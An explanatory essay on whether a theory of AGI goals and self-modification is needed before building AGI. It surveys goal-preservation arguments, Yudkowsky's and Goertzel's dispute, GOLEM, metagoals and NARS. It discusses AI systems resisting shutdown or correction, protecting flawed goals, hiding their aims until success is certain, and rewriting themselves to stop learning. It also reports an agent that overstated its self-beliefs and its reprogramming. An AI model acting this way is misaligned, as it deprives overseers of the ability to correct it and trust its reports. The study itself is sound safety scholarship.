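# Whether a theory of goals and self-modification is needed before building artificial general intelligence

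## Three claims about goal theory and the building of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires a system to equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Since about 2000, people who want to build such a machine and people who want to make it safe have argued about what has to come first. Some want a theory of the machine's goals, and of what happens to those goals when the machine rewrites its own program, before anyone builds it. Others think nobody can write such a theory in advance, because the facts it would have to explain will only come from working systems.

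The dispute mixes three claims. The building claim is that nobody can build AGI without a theory of goals and self-modification, however much computing power they have. The safety claim is that a team could build AGI without the theory but should not try, because the result would probably be a disaster. The adjustment claim is that the theory mainly helps people predict and tune the goals of systems they already have.

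A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Somebody who thinks that general intelligence consists largely in managing one's own goals may accept the building claim and not worry about safety, because nobody could build AGI without first having the theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the safety claim, does not seem to hold the building claim. In 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, he spoke of "a random AGI project 30 years from now that's about to destroy the world", which a project could only do if it had built AGI. An engineer might accept only the adjustment claim, pointing out that steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, which then helped people to build better engines. A person could also accept the adjustment claim for today's systems and the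 safety claim for much stronger ones.

Different evidence bears on each claim. If people built an AGI without a theory of goals, the building claim would be false, but the safety claim could still be true because it concerns what happens afterwards. The adjustment claim is the easiest to check on existing systems, because people can test whether a theory helps them predict and change those systems' behaviour.

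Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he proposed a goal design for what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably benefits people, even after it rewrites itself. Ben Goertzel, who has led several AGI projects, replied that builders should make early systems and form the theory from them. Pei Wang designed NARS, a reasoning system whose goals come from experience. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, made the best-known argument for why goals would persist. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, later questioned MIRI about its strategy. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built the large language models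 on which people can now try some of these ideas.

### Goals, utility functions and self-modification

A chess-playing robot can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its goal system is everything in it that determines which outcomes it pursues, including how it stores, derives and changes its goals. The robot might have a counter of games won and a rule for choosing moves that raise the count. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk given in 2008, points out that a robot built to make the counter as large as possible can add to the counter directly and stop playing chess. If the goal refers to games actually won, this shortcut does nothing to achieve it.

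An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. The robot's final goal is to win, and holding the centre of the board is an instrumental goal that a good player gives up whenever it stops helping.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, such as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so that we can describe an agent as preferring higher numbers. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome and adds the results to get the expected utility. A risky line of play that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6, so the agent prefers it to a certain draw.

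Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, parameters or goals, or builds its successor. The robot might replace its search routine with a faster one. Goal stability means that a system's final goals stay the same, or change only within bounds, when it modifies itself. With stable goals, the robot would still play to win after the change and would not start, for instance, prolonging its games.

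In a hard takeoff, an AGI improves itself from roughly human intelligence to far greater intelligence too fast for people to correct it. An AGI that could program as well as its makers might improve its own code, and the improved version might then find further improvements its makers had missed. Goertzel (2002) reported that guesses about the speed ranged from minutes or hours to years, and added that nobody had a way to estimate it.

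### The argument that an agent will keep its final goal

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, so we might expect their goals to survive even when they rewrite themselves. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the same tendency "goal-content integrity". He found "drive" misleading because people can have reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

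An agent compares its possible actions by how well their results serve its present final goal. If it swapped that goal for another, its future behaviour would serve the new goal, and the old one would probably be served less well. The agent has only the old goal when it chooses, so it has reason to refuse the swap and to stop other people from making it.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and can see that he would kill if he took it. erratio, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, varied the case by asking what if a serial killer is hiding under the bed, or if only Gandhi can stop a researcher who is about to complete a dangerous AI. These cases show how much the argument depends on consequences. If taking the pill would lead to a world that is better by Gandhi's present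 values, the same reasoning implies that he should take it.

The argument covers only final goals. An agent will revise its instrumental goals all the time as it learns. Bostrom also thought that, for software, preserving goals is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine, and a copy with the same final goal serves that goal equally well.

Both men listed exceptions. An agent might adopt a goal of keeping its promises, or of taking revenge even when that harms it, and show this goal to others so that they trust or fear it. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never matter. Or it might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Omohundro called these cases odd, but the promise-keeping one looks less odd in a world with many artificial agents that can inspect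 one another and want to make deals.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested how general the tendency is, given these exceptions, by assuming that nothing is known about an agent's desires and drawing them at random. In his simplest case, the agent will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it is bound to pick *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever it prefers of "keep and take *a*" and "keep and take *b*". If it changes them, it can only get "change and take *a*". The better of two random draws usually beats a third, with a probability of two in three if the draws are independent and come from the same continuous distribution. An agent with random desires is therefore more likely to prefer keeping them, as Bostrom had said. Gallow found no such bias towards most of the other things on Bostrom's list,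 such as surviving or acquiring resources.

He also gave a counterexample to goal preservation. In it, an agent's only goal is to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it gives the agent the goal of pressing the right-hand button, and pressing that one restores the original goal. The agent serves its original goal best by letting it change. Goal preservation is therefore a strong tendency across many situations, but not a law.

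### What the argument assumes

The claim that an agent will protect its final goal assumes that it has a definite one. Omohundro defended this assumption with a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited if it does not act as if it maximised expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for ticket after ticket and end up where they started. Omohundro thought a self-improving system would remove such flaws from itself. Bostrom was less sure that every flaw is worth removing, because an agent that never meets an exploiter loses little by being incoherent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical that optimisation must turn every agent into a maximiser of expected utility. If a system has only a loose bundle of habits and preferences, it may have no definite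 goal to protect.

The agent must also foresee the change, be able to prevent it, and judge it by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned these conditions into theorems by comparing three ways of valuing the future. They imagined a chess agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

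- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future by the utility function it will have by then. It uses the bug. If it discounts each later step by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the change earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible, and chess drops out of the picture.
- An "ignorant" agent predicts its future as though rewriting itself would not alter its later choices. It is indifferent to the bug and may wreck itself by accident.
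- A "realistic" agent predicts the effect of the rewrite and scores the result by its present utility function. It leaves the bug alone, because an agent content with any result would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that every later version of the realistic agent does as well, judged by the original utility function, as the first version would have done. The proof assumes an agent that always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops that assumption and shows that if the agent optimises imperfectly, its alignment with the original goal can decay exponentially through repeated self-modification. Incomplete knowledge of the world does not have this effect. Goertzel had raised a similar worry, without the mathematics, in *Novamente goal system* (2002), where he suggested that a small error in one rewrite becomes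 the starting point for the next.

Even where all the assumptions hold, an agent will preserve its goal whether or not the goal is a good one. If the goal is slightly wrong, the agent will protect it from designers who try to repair it, as firmly as it would protect the goal they intended. Everitt and colleagues drew this consequence from their own theorem. They added that a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns about human values has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

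This gives the safety claim much of its urgency, because the last chance to get the goal right may come before the agent can defend it. It also divides the theory into two problems, choosing a goal and keeping it stable. Choosing is the hard part for a near-perfect optimiser, which keeps its goal stable almost automatically. In a clumsy optimiser, even a well-chosen goal may decay, so someone needs to know how to prevent that. A builder with no theory has trouble in both cases, though people may still be able to change the goals of a system whose goals drift.

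### The premises of the safety claim

Whether building AGI without a theory of goals would probably end in disaster depends on how fast takeoff would be, whether people can correct early systems, whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and whether anyone can specify the right goals.

The case for urgency depends on speed, because a fast rise in machine intelligence may leave no second attempt. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, wrote in *AI Risk and Opportunity* that people cannot try out several intelligence explosions and keep the one that works best. If the rise takes decades, they can do something close to that, and much of the case for developing theory first no longer holds. Everitt and colleagues collected the arguments on both sides in a 2018 review and found little consensus. The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that the human level is a special threshold,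 and observed that a dog with a faster brain would still never play decent chess. Bostrom answered that speed alone could put a machine beyond control, since an AGI thinking a million times faster than a person would do more than a millennium of mental work in a day.

Even if takeoff is slow, it matters whether people can correct an AGI, because a mistake they can undo is rarely a catastrophe. Omohundro expected attempts at correction to fail. In his example, a chess robot has reason to resist being switched off because it would then win no more games, and if people deny it access to its own code, it may build another program to do the forbidden work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the inference behind this worry, which is that staying in operation would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue it. Gallow thinks this kind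 of inference is bad. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, but hardly anyone tries to become one, because the effort and the odds also matter. An agent might also resist a little without resisting at any cost. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that superintelligent agents might value keeping their options open, but points out that this does not show they would value it strongly enough to disempower humanity permanently.

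The adjustment claim holds only if what people learn by correcting early systems mostly applies to later ones. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that researchers can now test whether real systems act to preserve themselves, using language models that are connected to tools and work on tasks of several steps. But a test may not reveal a system's goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs well in training while pursuing something other than what its trainers rewarded. A chess robot that had only ever won by capturing the queen might have learned to capture queens rather than to win. In a 2016 exchange on the economics site Econlib, Yudkowsky added that an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them until it was almost certain to succeed.

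Tarsney proved that one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals, which limits what instrumental reasoning can predict. The predictions get better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A weak system never has that chance, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a strong one would behave. But this lack of evidence is also a reason to doubt confident predictions about strong systems that nobody has observed.

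Developers must also decide what to put into the goal system. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the proposal to program an AI to want what people want before it improves beyond human control. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not arrive at human values on its own. Someone has to supply them, and *Complexity of value*, an article on LessWrong, argues that they have no short description. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, for example, would not fit into a page of Python code. This is a stronger objection to writing the goal out by hand than to building a system that learns it from people, provided the system doesn't stop learning too early. Tarsney, who defends part of the argument for catastrophic risk, says it is unclear whether reliably aligning artificial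 agents will be hard. If it is easy, the safety claim fails. If nobody can do it, a theory of goal stability will not help much, and the argument for developing theory first becomes an argument against building AGI.

Someone who accepts the danger may still object that a cautious team will lose to a careless one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that the prospect of a rival getting there first feels much more real to people who say this than the prospect of killing everyone by their own mistake. He may have been right about them, but the objection stands, because a careless rival's mistake would be just as dangerous as their own.

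## Ben Goertzel's projects: build early systems, then form the theory

In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, a New York company where Ben Goertzel and his colleagues were trying to build AGI alongside some commercial software. As Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Yudkowsky hoped to persuade them to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. Goertzel carried on, and later led Novamente, then OpenCog, an open-source project begun in 2008, and then its successor, Hyperon. For more than twenty years he has held that people will learn how an AGI's goals behave mainly by building and studying weak AGIs. He has also written a good deal about goals, which shows how far a builder can get with theory before there is a machine to test it on.

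### A value system for Novamente

In his May 2002 essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel asked which values would last in a machine that keeps rewriting itself to become more intelligent, and how a builder could give it those values at the start.

His answer starts from a hypothesis he called the "dual network", in which a mind is a hierarchy of concepts that also has a web of sideways links. More abstract concepts sit higher and have more control, so the part of a mind that deals with "animal" has a good deal of control over the parts that deal with "dog" and "sheep". Values are one region of the network, with a few basic values near the top and the values people derive from them below. Nearly all human cultures value human life, for example, but they disagree about capital punishment and abortion.

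Yudkowsky's design in *Creating Friendly AI* made Friendliness to humans the top goal and everything else a subgoal, including staying alive and having new ideas. Goertzel thought this was backwards, because it placed a rather concrete value, being good to humans, above much more general ones. He believed that complex systems tend to settle into the dual-network form, so a machine that kept rewriting itself would rearrange its values to fit and might lose its Friendliness in the process.

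Yudkowsky expected a machine whose top goal was Friendliness to choose changes that made it more Friendly. This is the argument for goal preservation again. He seemed to think the chance of failure was fairly low, while Goertzel thought it was extremely high and admitted that nobody had the mathematics to settle it. I think they disagree about what controls how the machine rewrites itself.

If the machine's explicit goal directs the change, the machine will defend that goal even if the goal has an awkward place in the hierarchy. But Goertzel could be right if much of the change comes from self-organisation that no goal supervises. He expected such self-organisation only because of the dual-network hypothesis, which he had pieced together by intuition from several disciplines.

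Goertzel planned to give Novamente its values partly by wiring them in and partly by teaching them. The system's PleasureNode was a loose equivalent of the signals that carry pleasure into a human brain, and the system's simplest goal was to raise the node's satisfaction. Goertzel wired the node to what he called Easy values, which a program can measure mathematically from its first day. The node's satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, when it knew a diverse set of them, and when it preserved old ones that had been useful.

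The Hard values concerned life and happiness, and a newly started system has no concept of either. One option was to wait until Novamente had formed a concept of human happiness and then link that concept to the PleasureNode. But Novamente spread each concept over many nodes and links, so the programmers would have trouble finding it, linking it might alter it, and the system might later undo the link. Goertzel preferred training, in which teachers would directly raise the system's pleasure when it was with living things or happy people. This required the system to recognise them by sight and sound, and Goertzel had put off work on this ability for at least a couple of years.

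Goertzel expected the abstract Easy values to survive self-modification best, but they do the least for people. He warned that a system might reach superhuman intelligence while absorbed in mathematics or weather data, without ever learning to tell whether a human is happy. The PleasureNode also shares a weakness with Omohundro's chess robot and its counter of games won. A system that can rewrite its own code might raise the node's satisfaction without creating any patterns.

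One small detail in the essay does support building first. By running prototypes, Goertzel's team learned that these systems needed a separate goal of staying in good order. In theory, an AGI could work out that it should maintain itself because a broken machine is useless. But an early system has to treat using up all the available memory as bad long before it could reason its way to that conclusion.

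Goertzel called everything else in the essay speculation and intuition. He expected the problem to be much better understood in practice once there were "subhuman but still moderately intelligent AGI's to experiment with", and thought definitive claims before then would be inappropriate.

### The "Scary Idea"

In 2008, the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente gave OpenCog its first funding. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though he says he directed nothing there except OpenCog. The institute later lost interest in the project. When he blogged about his AGI work in 2010, readers who shared the institute's views left many comments hoping he would fail. He replied that October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published.

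The Scary Idea is that moving towards advanced AGI without a design for a provably harmless one will very probably end the human race. It adds a demanding standard of proof to the safety claim. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for it in print, so he constructed one from four premises and answered them.

- *A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.* Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether broad intelligence tends to bring some empathy with it.
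- *Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them.* He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
- *Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people will have little hope of stopping it.* He accepted that this could happen, but thought it very unlikely before a machine had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He expected the path to that level to be gradual.
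- *A hard takeoff from anything but a provably Friendly design will probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist.* He had no strong sense of the odds. They would depend on features of the machine that researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel's reply about fragile values is hard to reconcile with his 2002 essay. In it he pointed out that human moral codes vary enormously even though all humans share the same biology, and concluded that we shouldn't expect a machine built on other principles to arrive at our moral rules by itself. Variety among humans is little evidence of how far a machine's values could drift. His reply about takeoff is more important, because if it is right, builders will get a warning.

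Goertzel counted Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson among those who knew the institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. In a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread between firms through trade and copying. One project would therefore be unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world quickly, whatever its goals. Unlike Goertzel's position, this argument does not depend on early systems teaching us about machine ethics. It fails, though, if one AGI can make most of the innovations and keep them to itself.

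Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof applies to a mathematical computer, while a real one obeys physical laws that scientists may revise, and no proof can rule out aliens who plan to eat us once we become intelligent enough. These objections are weak because they apply equally to every safety calculation an engineer makes. His other two are stronger. A proof that a machine will pursue goal *G* is useful only if somebody can write *G* down precisely, and people know their own values mostly through habit, feeling and example. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) added that if the proof depends on the machine's surroundings, somebody must formalise those as well.

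Instead of a proof, Goertzel proposed a four-step plan. Researchers would build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study these systems' ethics as well as their thinking. They would then try to form a solid theory of intelligence and ethics from the results and from conceptual work. Finally, humanity would decide what to do next, such as going ahead with a superhuman AI, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny", a machine of at least human intelligence that would police dangerous technology, with no goal of radically rewriting itself.

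Goertzel and Pitt also argued for starting soon. The same AGI design takes longer to develop on today's computers and tools than it would in ten years, so people who start early will progress slowly enough for theory to keep up. If they wait, somebody who cares less about ethics may advance quickly on better hardware. The argument works only if the early builders do the ethical research while they have the time. Their work may also help everybody else build AGI faster, particularly when they publish the code.

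### Whether early systems could take off or mislead

Goertzel acknowledged that anyone who accepts the Scary Idea would consider even his early systems too dangerous to build, because one might take off while researchers were still studying it. He answered that a robot butler is nowhere near the level at which this could happen. He was more worried about nasty people using early AGIs for massive destruction.

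That answer deals with takeoff, but early systems could also mislead researchers. Yudkowsky's later point about an AI that hides its goals applies to a system clever enough to understand its position. A weaker system might mislead researchers without hiding anything, because an artificial toddler that never harms anyone may only lack the means. Goertzel's third step could help, since researchers can form a theory from toddlers, then test its predictions on helpers and later on something stronger. They would still have to reach the dangerous level before they could test the most important prediction.

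Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, discussed the essay with Goertzel in an exchange of letters, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He asked whether a vastly capable machine would decide to want something else if reshaping every molecule into a Mickey Mouse would maximize its utility function. He thought it would not, for Omohundro's reasons. If he was right, an AI toddler with a slightly wrong goal would not outgrow that goal as it became more intelligent.

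Goertzel doubted that such a machine was possible. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligence would probably run partly on processes that no explicit goal directs, and it might drift away from some goals and towards others. He had a strong intuition that it would drift away from "stupid" goals like the Mickey Mouse goal, which he called out of harmony with the cosmos. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and could not yet define a stupid goal. But if machines drift away from goals their builders gave them, they may also drift away from kindness, and Goertzel needs a reason to expect them to drift in a direction people would like.

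He also objected that Omohundro's drives would appear only in a population of separate AIs competing for resources. This seems wrong for goal preservation, because the argument for that drive applies equally well to an agent that is alone in the world.

Goertzel complained that people at the institute asserted the Scary Idea confidently but, when pressed, retreated to saying that the risk was above zero. Several had told him that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build one, and that he wanted to build a roughly human-like mind with a "Friendly-looking goal system" and raise it with care. Muehlhauser agreed that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write up the arguments for whatever he still believed after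 formalising them.

This counts against the institute's confidence in 2012. It does not show that Goertzel's plan was safe, since he was also relying on intuition, and a goal system can look Friendly without being Friendly. He told Muehlhauser he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. In 2025 he still granted that nobody can be certain AGI will not lead to human extinction, but he called the leap from that uncertainty to "everybody dies" a failure of imagination.

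### GOLEM, a design that was too costly to run

Goertzel theorised about goals without waiting for his early systems. Goertzel (2008) announced a paper on "goal drift", the gradual change of a system's goals through repeated self-modification, and warned readers not to mistake the equations for proof. By 2010 he had sketched a whole design, which *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) sets out at length. The design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), wraps around another AGI system and governs how that system changes.

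GOLEM searches for new programs that could replace the ones it is running. A separate component, a powerful but narrow AI, estimates the probabilities of different outcomes if each candidate were adopted. The system scores those outcomes by its original goal and adopts a candidate only if it scores higher than the current programs. Suppose the goal is to cure diseases, and one candidate is brilliant but would probably work on pure mathematics instead. It gets a low score, and GOLEM keeps searching. Every later version, however intelligent, must have been judged by the original goal before it was adopted. GOLEM resembles the "realistic" agent of Everitt and colleagues in this respect.

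Goertzel argued informally that GOLEM may keep its goals while it improves radically. The argument depends on the estimator's accuracy, because a program selected because of a forecasting error could influence every later choice. It also depends on someone having written down the original goal.

GOLEM's main problem was the enormous amount of computation needed to forecast what each candidate for a more intelligent program would do in the real world. In the IEET essay, Goertzel called it "horribly computationally inefficient" compared with OpenCog, though he also thought it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public. He had an argument that GOLEM would preserve its goals, but he could not build it, and he had no comparable argument for OpenCog, the system he was building.

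### Metagoals and the contraction mapping theorem

Goertzel (2024) proposed a less demanding approach in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. A metagoal is a goal about how a system's other goals may change. He wanted the system itself to try to keep its goals stable. He doubted that locking part of the code would work, because the adaptable parts would find ways around the locked ones, or the system might bribe somebody to unlock them.

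The simplest metagoal needs a metric *d*, a rule that gives the distance between any two sets of goals. If *G*(*t*) stands for the system's goals at time *t*, and *N* for the time between revisions, the metagoal asks that

*d*(*G*(*t*+*N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* · *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t*−*N*)), for some *c* below 1.

In words, each revision must change the goals by less than *c* times as much as the revision before it. If the first revision moves the goals by 0.1, the next moves them by less than 0.1*c*, the one after by less than 0.1*c*², and so on, so the total change is at most 0.1/(1 − *c*). With *c* = 0.5, the goals never end up more than 0.2 from where they began, however many revisions there are. With *c* = 0.95, the limit is 2, twenty times the first revision, so the rule can permit a lot of drift when *c* is close to 1.

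Goertzel used the contraction mapping theorem to argue that the system would settle down. The theorem concerns a function *F* that maps each point in a space to a point in the same space, reducing the distance between any two points to at most *c* times what it was, for some fixed *c* below 1. If the space has no gaps, *F* leaves exactly one point unchanged, and applying *F* repeatedly leads towards that point from any starting point. For example, if *F* halves every number, 8 goes to 4, 2 and 1, while 3 goes to 1.5 and 0.75, and both approach 0. Goertzel used *F* to represent how a period of thinking, acting and self-modification changes the probabilities of the system's possible states. He argued that the metagoal would make *F* a contraction on average, so the system would approach a stable pattern of behaviour.

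This argument has a gap because the metagoal compares one system with its own recent past, while the theorem compares two systems with each other. For example, two machines might have goals that start at 0 and 10 on some scale. If each goal moves up by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and keeps halving its step, the goals approach 0.2 and 10.2. Both machines obey a metagoal with *c* = 0.6, but their goals are still 10 apart, so the function that moved them is not a contraction. Goertzel described his treatment as semi-formal and his argument as heuristic, and a full proof would have to close this gap.

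If *F* is a contraction, a different worry arises, because every starting point leads to the same resting point. Two machines with the same metagoal, design and surroundings would end up alike even if one began kind and the other cruel. The builder's choice of first goals would then matter less than where the resting point lies. The theorem does not imply that this point is a good one, since indifference to people could be just as stable as kindness.

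Goertzel expected random events to keep nudging the system, so that the revisions would shrink to a small "tremor" but never quite stop. The limit of 0.1/(1 − *c*) then no longer applies. If every revision keeps moving the goals by 0.02, a thousand revisions in the same direction would move them by 20. Preventing this requires moving the goals back towards the original ones as well as restraining each change.

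Goertzel listed seven ways the argument could fail in practice. For example, the system might spend too little effort on the metagoal, or a rare shock might undo years of stability. The metric might not measure the kind of change that matters, and later self-modifications might bypass the metagoal. Nobody has shown that the revisions of any real AGI system contract. He also proposed metagoals that let goals keep evolving at a moderate pace, which suits his view that an intelligent system should be able to outgrow its first ideas. He thought developers could begin trying all of these metagoals on the early systems they already had.

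### What happened in OpenCog and Hyperon

In January 2012 Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented perhaps half of the OpenCog design. If the design was right, he expected the finished system to resemble a childlike idiot savant, which people would then have to educate. Its agents at that time were characters in a virtual world. Goertzel and Pitt described them as having built-in demands for energy, for certainty (which encouraged them to explore), and for "affiliation" (the company and attention of others). The team mainly wanted to understand how these demands interacted, and had not chosen them to promote friendliness. This was research on motivation in an early system, as the 2010 plan called for, but it barely dealt with ethics yet.

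Hyperon is a rebuilt version of OpenCog. Its main parts are the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a graph, and MeTTa, a programming language designed for programs that modify themselves. The ASI Alliance, a group that Goertzel heads, released a first alpha version for developers, and he said at the time that work remained. Goertzel introduced OmegaClaw, the first Hyperon system that an ordinary person can chat with, in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026). Ordinary large language models handle the conversation, and a fairly thin layer of Hyperon's memory and reasoning sits on top. Goertzel called it "definitely not human-level AGI yet". After eighteen years, OpenCog and Hyperon had produced research software and some interesting agents that depended on language models for conversation.

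Goertzel did use one of these agents, Max Botnick, to look into a question of ethics. A colleague had asked it to check seven of its beliefs about itself. According to the agent, five were inflated, and it discovered this only when another colleague challenged them. Goertzel then gave it a mathematical paper on honesty that he had written with the help of language models. The agent objected that the paper assumed a system can detect its own dishonesty, which it had just failed to do. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem that uses θ, the share of hidden contradictions that an audit finds. If θ is zero, no penalty for dishonesty can help, because the system cannot avoid faults it cannot detect. He concluded that such systems need regular audits, whether or not the system has noticed a problem.

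This is a sensible design lesson, and it came from an early system, much as Goertzel had hoped in 2002. But it is thin evidence about machine ethics, because it comes from one agent and its maker's account of their conversations, and the numbers don't quite agree. The agent first credited the colleague's challenge with catching five inflated beliefs, but later wrote that the colleague had caught two out of seven, and used that figure to estimate θ. Goertzel wrote in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself accordingly, but when he asked it a few days later, it said it had built and checked the audit code but was not yet running it in its continuous loop.

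Goertzel was still planning a more systematic study in late July 2026. *Goals That Grow Back* describes how he would measure whether an agent really has a goal. He argues that if the instruction "be honest" is deleted from a chatbot's prompt, usually nothing restores it, whereas a person's honesty also depends on memories, habits and relationships, and would probably regrow from them. He says that a system "possesses" a goal if its ordinary thinking and self-repair restore the goal after damage. To test this, researchers would copy an OmegaClaw agent into a sandbox, delete the goal's explicit statement, erase some of the memories that support it or cut its links to action, and time the recovery. They could use the results from several kinds of damage to calculate how much the goal can withstand, then check whether that figure predicts recovery from kinds left out of the calculation.

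The new theory also adds something the simplest metagoal lacked, a way to pull the system back towards its intended goal. It tracks how far the system is from holding that goal securely, and compares the drift repaired between changes with the drift that the next change and any accidental damage will add. If the repair is larger, the total drift stays below a fixed ceiling through any number of modifications. Otherwise, the goal can disappear in a finite number of steps that each look harmless. An experiment could show which case applies to a given agent, so this part of the theory is much easier to test than anything in the 2002 essay.

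However, an agent could also possess a bad goal in this sense, and its developers might delete it and find some weeks later that it had returned. Goertzel asks in the same post whether persistence is goodness or "just stubbornness", and his measure of recovery cannot settle that. He had not yet measured any recovery, but he wrote that the mathematical theory was done and that the experiments would follow soon.

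## Pei Wang's NARS: goals that come from experience

Goertzel hoped that early systems would show which goals last. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, goes further. He thinks an AGI's goals will mostly come from its experience after its designers switch it on, so nobody can work out how to make those goals good until there is a machine to teach. He bases this view on his detailed design, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS).

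### Intelligence with too little knowledge and time

*Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment and to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited processing power and memory. Problems can arrive at any moment, and a late answer may be worth less. The system must also accept problems of any content, including ones its designers never thought of. A program that only sorts lists is not intelligent by this definition, however fast it runs, because it already has all the knowledge it needs.

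Much of Wang's argument about goals follows from this definition. A system short of knowledge cannot treat any belief as an axiom, because the next observation may count against it. If the system is also short of time, it cannot check every consequence of a plan before acting.

NARS therefore attaches two numbers to each belief. The frequency, *f*, is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. The confidence, *c*, is usually *w*/(*w* + 1), where *w* is the total amount of evidence, so it rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If something has worked nine times out of ten, the belief that it works has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91.

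### A robot that waits by the door

Suppose the designers of a NARS robot give it the goal of keeping its battery charged. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, calls this an original goal because it comes from outside the system. The robot cannot plug itself in, but nine times out of ten when it has waited by the door, somebody has come in and plugged it in.

NARS combines the goal with this belief and derives a candidate goal, to wait by the door. It measures how desirable an event is with the same two numbers, which together are called the event's desire-value. According to *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026), the candidate goal's frequency is the product of the original goal's and the belief's frequencies, and its confidence is the product of all four of their numbers. If being charged has a desire-value with frequency 1.0 and confidence 0.9, then waiting by the door gets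 a frequency of 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.74.

Another goal might count against waiting, so NARS first uses the candidate to adjust the overall desire-value of waiting. It pursues the candidate only if 0.5 + *c*(*f* − 0.5) is above a threshold. Here the result is about 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.6 the robot goes to the door.

From then on, waiting by the door is a separate goal with its own priority. It competes with every other goal for processing time, including the one it came from. NARS keeps only a limited record of where a goal came from, because tracking the full history of every goal would take more resources than the system has.

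Now suppose the person with the charger moves to another office, and the robot's next ten waits bring no charge. On their own, these ten trials support a belief with a frequency of 0. Putting 0 into Xu's formula gives a conclusion with a confidence of 0, which counts as no evidence either way. So under this rule, the failures don't cancel the robot's earlier reason to wait. If visitors at the door also give the robot jobs, and it has a goal of being useful, waiting may gain support from a second source, and the robot could stand by the door until its battery runs out.

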